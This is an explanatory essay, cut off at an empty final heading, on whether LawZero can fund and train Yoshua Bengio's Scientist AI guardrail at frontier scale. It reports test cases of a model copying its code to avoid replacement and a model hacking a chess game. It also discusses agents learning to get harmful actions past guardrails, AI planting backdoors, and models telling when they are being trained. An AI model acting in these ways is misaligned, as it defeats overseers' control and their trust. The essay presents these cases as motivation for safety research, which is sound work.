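# Can LawZero train frontier-scale AI on nonprofit funding?

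## What LawZero is building and what it started with

LawZero is a nonprofit AI safety research organisation in Montréal. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind modern AI, launched it on 3 June 2025 with about US$30 million in donations. Its main project is Scientist AI, a system meant to estimate what is true and how likely things are, without having goals of its own. LawZero wants to use it first as a guardrail that estimates the risk of harm from an action another AI system proposes, and blocks the action if that risk is too high. The AI systems that most need this check come from companies with far larger budgets, so whether the project is feasible depends partly on money.

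LawZero grew out of Mila, the Québec AI institute that Bengio founded, and Mila remains its operating partner. Bengio began as president and scientific director, and by August 2025 he shared the presidency with Sam Ramadori, the executive director. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio traced the project to a change in his research in 2023, when he saw how fast private laboratories were moving towards human-level AI. Nobody knew how to make sure such systems would not harm people. He also pointed to early warning signs from tests. In one test, a model that learned it would be replaced copied its code into the system where the new version would run. In another, a model that was losing at chess hacked the computer to win.

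Bengio had two reasons for making LawZero a nonprofit. In its launch release, LawZero (2025) said the structure would keep it "insulated from market and government pressures", which it thought could compromise safety. In an interview for Axios' *AI pioneer Bengio launches $30M nonprofit to rethink safety*, Bengio added that no single person, company or government should decide alone what to do with AI that matches or exceeds people. But a nonprofit has no shares to sell, so it cannot raise billions from investors who expect a return, as AI companies do. It depends on gifts, grants and whatever it can earn. LawZero's claim to independence has narrowed since governments became funders. On its home page in December 2026, it thanks "government partners" and mentions insulation only from market pressures.

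### How Scientist AI would work

Companies usually build a leading model in two stages. They train it on a vast amount of human text until it can predict how a text continues, then adjust it by rewarding the responses that people prefer. Bengio told Axios that both stages give rise to "uncontrolled agency". In AI, an agent is a system that acts to achieve a goal. He worries that a model picks up goals nobody chose, either by imitating people or by learning to win their approval.

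LawZero described its alternative in a non-technical white paper in February 2026. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a design that changes the training data, the training signal and the way the system reasons.

The change to the data is called contextualisation. LawZero would rewrite the training text so that every claim carries its source. For example, the model would learn that Ptolemy wrote "The Sun revolves around the Earth", which is true even though the claim itself is false. The model would have to estimate whether a claim is true using the evidence as a whole. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of an internet flooded with text saying that the Earth is flat. A model trained on that text in the ordinary way would come to repeat the claim, whereas contextualised training would mostly teach the model about the people who make it.

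There is no finished method for contextualisation yet. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), LawZero's formal safety case by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, lists only the requirements a method must meet. Contextualisation may also be expensive. The training text for a large model runs to trillions of words, so LawZero would presumably need another AI model to rewrite it, and would have to pay for that before training began.

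Consequence invariance, the change to the training signal, means that nothing in training depends on what happens in the world after the system answers. Training corrects an estimate when it explains the data poorly, and never rewards one for leading to a good result. This excludes standard reinforcement learning, in which a model acts, receives a score for the outcome and shifts towards whatever scored well. If the training signal carries no information about an answer's effects, the argument goes, the system cannot learn to distort its answers to influence what happens. It can still predict consequences, including those of its own answers, which it must do to be useful as a guardrail.

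Fornasiere and colleagues start training from a network with random parameters because, they argue, such a network is very unlikely to contain a coherent goal. The safety case makes the same assumption and also requires all the training data to be contextualised. LawZero could save money by further training an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters. But such a model has already learned by imitating human text, so the formal argument, as written, would not apply to it. LawZero could still learn a good deal from experiments with open-weight models, but the full safety argument seems to require training from scratch, which costs more.

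The remaining part of the design splits the reasoning between two components. A generator proposes hypotheses and chains of argument, and an estimator assigns probabilities to them. If the question is whether a drug will treat a lung disease, the generator might propose that the drug reaches lung tissue in a sufficient dose, and the estimator would estimate how likely that is and how far it supports the conclusion. Only the estimator has to be neutral, because a misleading argument from the generator does little harm as long as the estimator scores it without bias, much as a mathematician can check a proof without trusting its author.

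### A guardrail at work

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to maintain its servers, and the agent proposes running a script that deletes old files to free disk space. Before the script runs, the estimator calculates the probability that it will destroy patient records. If the estimate is 3 per cent and the hospital has set its threshold at 1 per cent, the guardrail blocks the script, and the agent has to find another way or ask a person.

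The safety case uses a slightly more refined rule. It compares the risk of taking the action with the risk of doing nothing, and blocks the action if it raises the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount. (The odds are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm, so a fixed rise in log-odds is a fixed multiple of the odds.) In the hospital's case, doing nothing might carry a risk of 0.1 per cent, since a full disk can also lose records. Running the script would then multiply the odds of harm by about 31, so a threshold set at a tenfold rise would block it. If doing nothing carried a risk of 2 per cent, the script would multiply the odds by only about one and a half and could run.

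All of this depends on the estimator being accurate, and accuracy takes compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. Bengio and colleagues treat the estimator as an approximation to an ideal, the probability that follows by exact Bayesian reasoning from the data and a set of starting assumptions. More compute brings the estimator closer to that ideal, and they propose a margin for error until it gets there. If the threshold is 1 per cent and the estimator can be off by 0.8 percentage points in either direction, the guardrail may pass only actions that it scores below 0.2 per cent, so it will block a lot of harmless work. If the error falls to 0.1 points, the limit rises to 0.9 per cent. A guardrail with too little compute therefore either blocks too many harmless actions or, if its operators drop the margin, gives weak protection.

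The formal safety result does not fill this gap. It bounds the probability that training yields a dangerous predictor by multiplying two quantities: the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with similar training error, and the factor by which training might increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are small. The result does not cover harm from errors caused only by too little data or compute, so a poor estimator could satisfy the theorem and still approve a dangerous script.

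### Why capable models need compute

A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training is the process of adjusting them. A computer feeds the network a piece of data, measures how far its prediction was off, works out how each parameter contributed to the error, and shifts every parameter slightly. It then does the same with the next piece, through the whole dataset. Engineers measure the work in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six FLOP for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of a word:

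training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

By this rule, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations (FLOP). A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need more than 470 years to perform them. Ten thousand such chips, working together without losses, would need about 17 days. Models tend to improve fairly predictably as developers increase both the parameters and the text, but doubling both quadruples the compute. This is the main reason a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence at a given date, costs so much.

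A training run is the computation that produces one finished model. Its cost is the easiest to estimate, and published figures for a model's cost often include nothing else. It is also hard to pay for in instalments, because a large run needs thousands of linked chips for weeks. An organisation that can afford only a tenth of a large run has to train a smaller model.

Before the full-scale training run, researchers train many smaller models to find out which data, settings and training methods work, and some of those models fail. LawZero probably has more to find out at this stage than a company that is refining a known recipe. Besides the missing algorithm for contextualisation, Fornasiere and colleagues describe one step in their training scheme as an open problem: accurately predicting what would happen if the system gave a different answer from the one it actually gives. They say LawZero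 is testing each component at increasing scales. This work already requires substantial computing resources. When the chipmaker NVIDIA donated some in July 2026, LawZero (2026) called such access "essential" to training and evaluating core components at scale.

People tend to forget the compute needed for daily use, which could be large for a guardrail. Running a model takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token it processes. If the 100-billion-parameter model above reads 5,000 tokens of context to judge one proposed action, it uses only about 10¹⁵ FLOP, or two and a half seconds on the same chip. But the safety case also describes a slower mode, in which the system averages its estimate over several explanations proposed by the generator. If it used twenty explanations, each needing a full pass, and checked a million actions a day, it would use about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, slightly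 more than the training run. Engineers could reduce this by reusing work between passes, and customers might pay the running costs. Even so, if LawZero's budget covered only training, it could not offer the model widely.

### The launch budget

LawZero's launch release named five donors to its start-up phase but gave no amounts: the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving; Schmidt Sciences, the research funder of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy; and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages charitable funds for individual donors. The total of about US$30 million comes from Bengio's interview with Axios. *How to keep AI in check?*, an article in the magazine Be Giant, gives $40 million, which is about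 the same sum if that is in Canadian dollars.

Axios reported that LawZero had about 15 staff and planned to hire many more. Bengio said the initial funding should pay for the basic research for about 18 months, from June 2025 to about December 2026. That is roughly US$20 million a year. LawZero (2025) said a Gates Foundation grant in August 2025 brought the total raised to over US$35 million. At the same rate of spending, an extra US$5 million would last three months.

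Bengio's estimate covered basic research, so it was a budget for people and experiments. He did not say that US$30 million would pay for a frontier training run or for running a guardrail on other companies' agents. Axios noted at the time that LawZero might struggle to raise larger rounds. Bengio replied that he did not see future funding as a roadblock because he was sure more funders now understood the risks, and he named governments as possible backers.

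He was right about the governments. In September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026), roughly seven times the launch money. LawZero now plans to show its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant. Whether it can train AI at the scale of the leading companies may therefore depend on whether we consider the original team of about 15 with US$30 million or a larger organisation with the sums committed since.

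## The case for starting small and the sceptics' case against it

Bengio wants to show with small models that Scientist AI works, then persuade companies, governments or large donors to pay for a frontier training run, which he does not expect LawZero to fund by itself. He set out this plan gradually in interviews between June 2025 and April 2026, and was more specific about money in the later ones.

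### A demonstration first, billions later

At the launch, Bengio spoke about compute only in general terms. *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Has a Plan to Make AI More Trustworthy* (Booth, 2025) quoted him as saying that LawZero wanted to raise more money because "we'll need significant compute". *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (Campus Technology, 2025) reported that LawZero planned to start with open-source models and scale up through partnerships with governments or other research institutions.

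The plan also involved AI companies, which could overlay Scientist AI on their own models to stop dangerous actions, as Samuel explained in introducing an interview with Bengio for Vox. Bengio doubted that the companies would do enough of the research themselves. He told the Financial Times that the race between laboratories pushes them towards capability and away from investment in safety (cited in Nolan, 2025, *AI godfather Yoshua Bengio says current AI models are showing dangerous behaviors*).

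In January 2026, Bengio told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year because his research pointed to a technical solution. Three months later, he told Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that talks with governments would probably soon raise LawZero's funding from about US$35 million to the hundreds of millions. He called that "peanuts" compared with the leading companies' money, but enough for a proof of concept. He said training a full-scale model from scratch would take billions, which he hoped the proof of concept would persuade others to provide.

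The September 2026 commitments from Canada and Germany confirmed his forecast about governments. By his figures, LawZero therefore has enough money for the demonstration but not for the full-scale model.

Bengio also said LawZero would first release its contextualisation pipeline, the software that rewrites the training data. Engineers would decide how to label each source as a whole, so nobody would have to check individual statements. LawZero would then build a guardrail, either a small one or one made by further training an open-weight model. The last and most ambitious step is an agent built from the same predictor, which would choose actions based on how likely each one is to achieve the user's goal without causing harm. Bengio thought that might take "more years than months". It would also need about as much compute as the best existing models, and he said "my little nonprofit wouldn't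 be able to do that".

LawZero's managers described a similar sequence in July. Catherine Saine, its vice-president of operations, said the immediate goal was a tool to attach to existing models (Patriquin, 2026, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*). A completely new model to rival ChatGPT or Claude might come at the end. LawZero had about 40 staff, and Ramadori wanted 100 within a year and well over 300 eventually. He was asking the federal government for money, partly to pay for compute.

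### How capable the guardrail must be

In June 2025, Campus Technology reported Bengio's view that a safeguard must be "at least as smart" as the agent it monitors. If that means a guardrail needs as much compute as the agent, LawZero's costs will rise with those of frontier AI. But in April 2026 he told 80,000 Hours that a guardrail would not need as much compute, because it specialises in predicting harm. Later in the interview he warned that an agent could defeat a monitor less smart than itself.

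These statements are compatible if the guardrail only has to match the agent at judging harm. How much compute this narrower requirement saves probably depends on the action. A fairly small model might recognise that a script will delete patient records. But if a highly capable agent hides a flaw in thousands of lines of code, the guardrail may have to understand code about as well as the agent does. Bengio worries most about cases like this. He fears that companies will use AI to design its successors, and that the AI will plant backdoors in code too complicated for people to check.

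Wiblin suggested, and Bengio agreed, that a monitor as capable as the agent would roughly double the compute bill, since someone would have to train two models. A company that already pays for the agent might accept the extra cost for the sake of safety, but LawZero would have to raise the full cost of the second model.

Another problem may persist even with extra compute. If a company trains an agent by reinforcement learning and the agent learns which of its actions the guardrail has rejected, it could start proposing harmful actions that the guardrail wrongly passes. Bengio called the fully adversarial version of this "hopeless", because no neural network is free of errors. He offered two defences. The guardrail can estimate how reliable its own answer is and reject the action when that estimate is low. Or a developer can train the agent and the guardrail together, as one network, and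 keep the agent away from situations where the guardrail is uncertain.

Joint training is the stronger defence, but it means training the agent as well as the guardrail, which brings back the cost of frontier-scale training. The guardrail LawZero can afford to build would therefore have to work with agents that others trained. Bengio accepts that this guardrail is not a full solution. He wants companies to add it to their existing monitors to give more time to develop the agent.

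A weaker guardrail could still be worth having. Wiblin pointed out that Anthropic was using its Mythos model to monitor Mythos, which makes little sense if the company does not trust the model. A less intelligent guardrail built differently would at least be independent, and Bengio agreed completely.

### What the small experiments can show

In one of the two kinds of experiment Bengio described to 80,000 Hours, LawZero would train models from scratch, each with fewer than about 10 billion parameters. It would compare each with an ordinary open-weight model of the same size, trained on the same data, to see which was more honest and whether the Scientist AI version had lost any capability.

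This is within reach of a small organisation. By the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, training a model with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. A thousand chips of the kind described earlier, working without losses, would finish in three and a half days. The real figure could be higher, because Scientist AI must also look for an explanation of why a person made each claim it reads. Bengio does not expect the cost to be very different from that of ordinary training. Training small models is a cheap way to check this before scaling up. If the method doubled the compute, a billion-dollar training run would cost two billion dollars.

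The other kind of experiment starts with a larger open-weight model, preferably one that has not yet been through reinforcement learning, and continues its training with Scientist AI's data and objective. The resulting model would be much more capable than the small ones, and Bengio said it would "probably" be fine even without the mathematical guarantee. He hopes to see deception fall as the extra training continues, while capability holds steady.

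LawZero has already run into trouble measuring capability. Bengio said that most open-weight models seem to have been trained too closely on the standard tests, so their scores drop after a little further training on anything. A lower score might mean that Scientist AI training had damaged the model, or only that it had lost some of its test preparation. One way to tell would be to give a second copy of the model the same amount of further training on ordinary text and compare their scores.

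One of the papers on LawZero's research page reports results from existing language models. The researchers disturbed the numbers inside a model while it read a particular sentence, either by setting some of them to zero or by adding random noise. They then asked the model which sentence it had been reading at the time. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn from labelled examples to tell the two kinds of disturbance apart. Because developers sometimes set numbers to zero in this way during training, the researchers suggest that a model might be able to tell when it is being trained. That supports Bengio's worries about current systems, but the paper does not test his alternative, Scientist AI.

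More compute would not remove every source of error either. It brings the estimator closer to the ideal that Bengio and colleagues describe, but that ideal still depends on the quality of the training data. If nothing in the data showed that a hospital's new backup software can corrupt patient records, even a perfect calculation could miss the danger. A larger budget for chips would have to come with good data about the relevant harms.

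### Whether the money will come

Axios raised doubts about LawZero's fundraising at the launch, and Booth quantified them. Even ten times the launch money, he wrote, would be small beside the roughly US$200 billion that technology giants had spent on AI the year before. That would be US$300 million, or 0.15 per cent of their spending. The comparison is a little harsh, since the giants' spending also covers data centres that serve customers. But even with the government commitments that have since taken LawZero most of the way to Booth's tenfold figure, it is still far short of the billions that Bengio says a full-scale model needs.

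Bengio's confidence about funding has held up so far, but it is less clear whether anyone will pay for the next stage. He believes Scientist AI is likely to be more capable than companies' own models. Wiblin suggested that, if so, companies would already be investing heavily in it. Bengio replied that they did not understand the proposal, partly because he had not yet published the mathematics. He also thought competition left them too little attention for a different approach, even though they had the money. LawZero published its formal safety case that summer, so lack of understanding will become a weaker explanation with time.

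In the comments on *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, Wiblin's May 2026 post about the interview, a commenter called Linch gave a different reason for doubt, arguing that a system that answers questions will lose to one that acts. Linch imagined an army whose AI advises soldiers where to aim facing one whose AI does the shooting. Much the same would apply to a business that takes advice from an AI and a rival staffed entirely by AIs. Linch therefore expected that Scientist AI "won't be competitive" and would exist alongside more dangerous systems. Another commenter, MichaelDickens, thought Scientist AI would be more promising if a global ban on superintelligent AI came first, because otherwise many people would never ask it whether their plans were safe, and others would race ahead whatever it told them.

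Bengio answers Linch's point with an agent he hopes to build later, which would learn from records of what other agents did and what happened next, without being rewarded for results. Linch knew about this idea but could not see how prediction alone would match reinforcement learning at practical tasks. Until someone builds the agent, there is little evidence to settle the matter. The objection applies less to the guardrail because somebody else's AI does the acting. Bengio expects the first customers to be in areas such as banking, where a reckless action is costly and buyers might accept a less capable system.

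Donors also have other ways to spend money on safety. Wiblin gave an example in which patching current systems cuts the risk of disaster from 50 per cent to 10 per cent, a drop of 40 percentage points that leaves only 10 to remove. Someone who believed those numbers, and thought both jobs cost about the same, would fund the patches first. Bengio thinks the world should try both, and that his approach would cost a fraction of what the companies spend. He also considers even a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe unacceptable, so removing the last 10 points matters more to him than it does in the example.

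### Whether it will come in time

Wiblin's summary of the interview mentions unnamed critics who think the frontier moves too fast and costs too much to match. In their view, Scientist AI could work as intended and still arrive too late to matter.

A guardrail that needs less compute than the agent would only delay LawZero's funding problem. Suppose it needs a tenth of the agent's compute, and the compute used for the largest training runs doubles every year. In a little over three years, a guardrail for the newest agent would need as much compute as today's agent does, and LawZero's budget would still have to double every year.

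Bengio has a reasonable reply on the engineering. Scientist AI can use the same kinds of neural network as everyone else, so improvements in areas such as memory should carry over, at least where companies publish them. He also wants a research programme that has something to offer whenever time runs out. An early guardrail may not meet all the conditions of the mathematical argument, but companies could use it while LawZero works on a better one.

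Bengio admits that this might not be fast enough, but he argues for going ahead because the stakes are very high and he sees no better path. That is a good reason to fund the research, but it does not make the project more likely to finish in time. Wiblin also worried that companies might be too busy to look at good results if they came, and Bengio shared the concern. He said the best he could do was provide enough evidence to make them pay attention.

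### Whether a small success would carry over

A method can work on a model with 10 billion parameters and fail on one many times larger. Small models may be too weak to deceive anyone in the ways that worry Bengio, so an honest small model would be only modest evidence that a powerful one would be honest too. None of these critics makes quite this argument about LawZero, but Wiblin raised a closely related one.

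It concerns how Scientist AI learns to talk about truth. Most of its training data records only what people said. The statements it can treat as facts come mainly from areas such as mathematics, computer programs and scientific measurement. But a guardrail has to answer questions about people and society, where there are few such facts. Wiblin could imagine the method carrying over well to psychology, or "completely falling apart".

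Bengio thinks that if the system fails, it will be by being unsure. It would give a probability far from 0 or 1, and the guardrail would probably block the action. This is safe but could make the product useless. In the hospital example, where the threshold is 1 per cent, an estimator that outputs 20 per cent whenever it lacks information would cause almost every unfamiliar action to be blocked. Bengio's reply also assumes that the system can detect when it doesn't know enough, and that ability might not carry over to harder questions.

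The formal safety case offers some reason to expect better. Bengio and colleagues argue that the same training makes the predictor both accurate and safe, because a dangerous predictor would have to depart from the ideal answer in a coordinated way across many questions. If they are right, a larger and better-trained model should be no more dangerous than a small one. But this depends on assumptions about training that nobody has checked at scale, and LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* accepts that those assumptions would benefit from "empirical stress-testing". Testing several sizes of model would be more informative than testing one. If the advantage in honesty held steady or grew from 1 billion to 10 billion to 30 billion parameters, a funder would have some reason to expect it at the next size up.

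### OpenAI's example

OpenAI also began as a nonprofit, in 2015. It aimed to make artificial general intelligence benefit all of humanity and to counterbalance for-profit companies. In 2019 it opened a for-profit arm, which could offer investors a return. Booth recounted this history in his article on LawZero's launch and noted that OpenAI had since become one of the world's most valuable private companies. By March 2026 its valuation had reached US$852 billion, according to Patriquin. Critics, including former staff, say it has drifted from its founding ideals.

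Bengio shares the critics' doubts. According to The Decoder, he told the Financial Times that he did not expect commercial laboratories such as OpenAI to keep to their original missions. He also pointed out that in 2024 OpenAI disbanded its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people.

When Booth raised the precedent, Bengio said that LawZero had "the hindsight of maybe what not to do". He wanted to avoid profit incentives and to bring governments into LawZero's governance. These measures could make it harder for LawZero to change its mission, but they would not reduce the cost of compute. If LawZero tried to train a frontier model itself and governments stopped paying, it would face much the same temptation to bring in investors.

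Starting small is a better defence, because LawZero would not have to raise the billions itself. But whoever paid for the full-scale model would probably expect to control it. If a company paid, LawZero could remain a nonprofit while its method became part of a commercial product. Bengio would prefer a coalition of governments to fund the most advanced systems and share control of them.

LawZero may face some commercial pressure sooner. Patriquin found it developing products to sell, under an executive director who had previously run a start-up. Ramadori told him that if other companies' models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product, the staff would still open champagne. That attitude would be easier to maintain while grants cover the payroll than if 300 employees depended on sales.

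### Compute and money

Bengio and the sceptics disagree about how much compute a useful guardrail needs. LawZero could test this by training guardrails of several sizes and measuring how many harmful actions a strong agent gets past each one. If the number stopped falling while the guardrails were still much smaller than the agent, Bengio would be right that specialisation saves compute. If it kept falling up to the agent's size, LawZero would need a budget like those of the companies it wants to check.

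Bengio and the sceptics also disagree about whether anyone will provide the billions needed for a full-scale model. Bengio thinks good evidence from small models will persuade companies or governments to fund one, while the sceptics expect competition to keep companies on their present course. If a small guardrail proves good enough, LawZero might need only hundreds of millions, and the disagreement would matter less.

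## What a competitive model costs and what LawZero's money buys

Bengio expects a full-scale Scientist AI to cost billions, and public estimates support this. The cost of one training run is easily confused with a company's yearly compute bill, which is many times larger because it also covers experiments, abandoned models and running models for customers.

### One training run and a year's compute

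Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, had the most expensive training run with a detailed public estimate. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates that the run took 246 million hours on NVIDIA's H100 chips, which comes to US$490 million at rental prices of about US$2 an hour. It also estimates that the run used about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (FLOP). These figures are rough because xAI's public statements were vague.

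Newer models have probably used more compute. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while training cost has grown 3.5-fold a year. If Grok 4 was typical of frontier models in mid-2025, a typical frontier training run in mid-2026 would, at those growth rates, have taken 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP and cost about US$1.7 billion. Informal guesses about the largest models of 2026 are lower, at around 10²⁷ FLOP.

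Companies spend far more than this in a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent US$5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and US$1.8 billion on running its models. Only about US$500 million went into the final training runs of the models it released. Epoch AI says OpenAI committed to spending about US$50 billion on compute for 2026.

Anthropic's figures are firmer because the company had to disclose them in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. It spent US$8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from US$2.334 billion a year earlier, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the third quarter alone at nearly US$10 billion. At that rate, Anthropic spends the equivalent of C$300 million every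 two days.

Anthropic has also promised to spend US$542–567 billion on future compute and infrastructure (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the commitments at roughly US$800 billion. The difference may come from data-centre leases and deals with SpaceX, which Forlini lists separately and which total about US$246 billion.

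None of these sums is the price of a model. Anthropic took in US$11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent US$5.6 billion on compute, much of it presumably to serve paying customers. LawZero doesn't need to match that. Research and development spending is a more useful comparison, and the final training run is also a small part of that. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the final run's share at 9.6 per cent for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 per cent for the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6 per cent for its rival MiniMax. Most of the rest went on experiments, on generating training data and on models that were never released.

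### Converting LawZero's budgets into compute

Two steps turn a budget into FLOP:

chip-hours = compute budget ÷ hourly price

FLOP = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak speed × share of peak achieved

Suppose a developer has US$20 million and rents chips at US$2 an hour. That pays for 10 million chip-hours, or 3.6 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds. If each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and sustains 40 per cent of that, the total is about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

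Denain and Wu use less favourable figures. They assume that a chip costs US$1.50–3.00 an hour, has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and achieves 15–35 per cent of that peak in the main stage of training. At US$2 an hour and 25 per cent of peak, a dollar pays for about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

LawZero also has to pay staff. A 2024 study by Epoch AI found that research staff accounted for 29–49 per cent of the cost of developing several well-known models. In February 2026, LawZero was planning a team of over 200, according to *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* (Hemmadi, 2026). If each employee cost C$250,000 a year, 200 of them would cost C$150 million over three years, half of the government commitments. The table therefore assumes that LawZero spends half of each budget on compute. It converts Canadian dollars at 72 US cents, so C$300 million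 is US$216 million.

| | Launch budget: US$30 million | Government commitments: C$300 million |
|---|---|---|
| Half for compute | US$15 million | US$108 million |
| Chip-hours at US$2 | 7.5 million | 54 million |
| FLOP with everything in one run | 7 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4's compute compared with that run | about 75 times as much | about 10 times as much |
| FLOP with 10–23 per cent in the final run | 0.7–1.5 × 10²⁴ | 0.5–1.1 × 10²⁵ |

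At the extremes of Denain and Wu's price and efficiency ranges, the FLOP figures would fall by 60 per cent or nearly double, but neither change would close the gap. If LawZero divided its compute as OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax did, the C$300 million would pay for a final run 45 to 100 times smaller than Grok 4's, and Grok 4 is well over a year old. Even if LawZero spent the entire C$300 million on one run and nothing on staff, the run would use only about 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 3 was the first model to exceed that amount, in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected that about 30 models would have exceeded it by the start of 2027.

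Scientist AI could cost less to train because LawZero would avoid standard reinforcement learning, in which the model has to generate a lot of text, an inefficient use of chips. But Scientist AI would also have to generate text to search for explanations of its data, so the saving may be small.

Contextualisation would add a cost. If LawZero used a model with 100 billion parameters to rewrite 10 trillion tokens, and the new text was as long as the old, the rewriting would take 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, at two FLOP per parameter for each token read or written. Chips usually achieve a smaller share of their peak when running a model than when training one. At 10 per cent of peak, the rewriting would cost about US$22 million, a fifth of the compute money in the larger budget. A model a tenth of the size would do it for about US$2 million, if it were good enough. Labelling whole sources, as Bengio suggests,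 might be cheaper still.

### Low-cost Chinese models

People who argue that smaller companies can compete with the giants usually cite the Chinese company DeepSeek. In December 2024 it reported that training its V3 model had taken 2.8 million chip-hours, worth US$5.6 million at US$2 an hour. The training took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming six FLOP per token for each parameter the model uses to process that token. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4o, released seven months before V3, took 1–5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. V3 did about as well as GPT-4o on many standard tests.

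LawZero's launch budget could have paid for that run, with money left over. But DeepSeek said its US$5.6 million figure excluded the earlier research and experiments behind its training method, and the figure didn't cover salaries. An organisation that already had the method could repeat the run for about US$5.6 million.

The accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai give a better idea of the full cost, because both companies disclosed their spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. In the year Denain and Wu examined for each company, MiniMax spent US$141 million on compute for research and development, and Z.ai spent US$216 million. They estimate that about US$32 million and US$27 million of that, respectively, went into final training runs. Z.ai therefore spent the equivalent of the entire C$300 million in one year on compute alone.

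That is encouraging for LawZero, since Z.ai is a serious competitor. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* ranked Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model at cybersecurity tasks, about six or seven months behind the best closed models. But Z.ai may have been spending much more by then.

Followers can also save money by learning from the leaders, but LawZero could do only some of this. Denain and Wu report that Anthropic says MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from its Claude models to use as training material. This technique, distillation, teaches one model to imitate another. LawZero could borrow published ideas about network design or running chips efficiently, but training Scientist AI to imitate Claude's answers would bring back the imitation that the design is supposed to remove. LawZero would also have to work out contextualisation and its new training objective for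 itself. The share of its spending that goes to experiments is therefore more likely to resemble OpenAI's than MiniMax's.

### Models from nonprofits and public bodies

Nonprofits and universities have trained capable models from scratch. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, whose larger version has 70 billion parameters. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which works out to about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and would cost about US$14 million at the prices above. Grok 4, released two months earlier, used about 80 times as much compute.

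The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, released Olmo 3 in November 2025. Its largest version has 32 billion parameters and was trained on about 6 trillion tokens, so training took roughly 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The same conversion puts the cost at under US$3 million. Grok 4 used more than 400 times as much compute.

Both projects are good precedents for the middle of LawZero's plan, because they show that a nonprofit can train a useful model for a few million dollars. They are not good precedents for the end of the plan, because neither Ai2 nor the Swiss project has come close to using the compute of a frontier run.

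Olmo could also save LawZero some money in its planned comparison of small Scientist AI models with ordinary ones. Most developers of open-weight models keep their training data private, but Ai2 publishes its data and code along with the finished models. LawZero could contextualise Ai2's text, train a model of the same size on it, and use Olmo as the ordinary model in the comparison.

### Starting from an open-weight model

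LawZero could get much closer to the frontier by further training a model that somebody else has paid for. In the earlier example, training a model with 100 billion parameters from scratch on 10 trillion tokens would cost about US$13 million. Training it on another 500 billion tokens would cost under US$700,000, so LawZero could afford to try many versions.

The information company Thomson Reuters took this route for its Thomson models. It started from two open-weight models by the Chinese company Alibaba, the larger with 397 billion parameters, and retrained them with no more than three dozen engineers and scientists. They never had more than 368 of NVIDIA's B200 chips, which are newer and faster than the H100. If each chip rented for US$4 an hour, renting all 368 for a year would cost about US$13 million. Thomson Reuters describes the result as frontier performance, but it is judging its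 own product, and a model that is excellent at professional work may not be good at recognising dangerous actions.

Starting from an open-weight model also lets a small team benefit from other developers' progress. Thomson Reuters (2026) reports that it changed its starting model many times as better ones came out. LawZero could do the same, but it would have to repeat the extra training and the safety tests after each change. It would also depend on companies continuing to publish their best models.

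Starting from an open-weight model means losing the formal safety argument, and the model may also keep habits it learned by imitating people. In *The Case for Scientist AI*, LawZero warns that even a perfect replica of a human scientist would have a person's loyalties and might flatter its users. Fairly brief further training might teach an open-weight model to state sensible probabilities but leave such habits in place.

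Developers may not even know which habits a model has picked up. Denain and Wu mention a test by Andon Labs in which Z.ai's GLM-5 often identified itself as Claude. The cause could be deliberate distillation or the amount of AI-written text on the internet. Either way, Z.ai presumably didn't intend for GLM-5 to misidentify itself. A tendency to be lenient toward other AI systems would be much harder to spot than a mistaken name, and it would matter more in a guardrail.

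To look for such tendencies, LawZero could train a small Scientist AI from scratch, retrain an open-weight model of similar ability, and measure how often each approves harmful actions by an agent it has reason to favour. If the two did equally well, retraining, the cheaper option, would look much safer. The experiment would cost a few million dollars at most.

### Running a guardrail beside every agent

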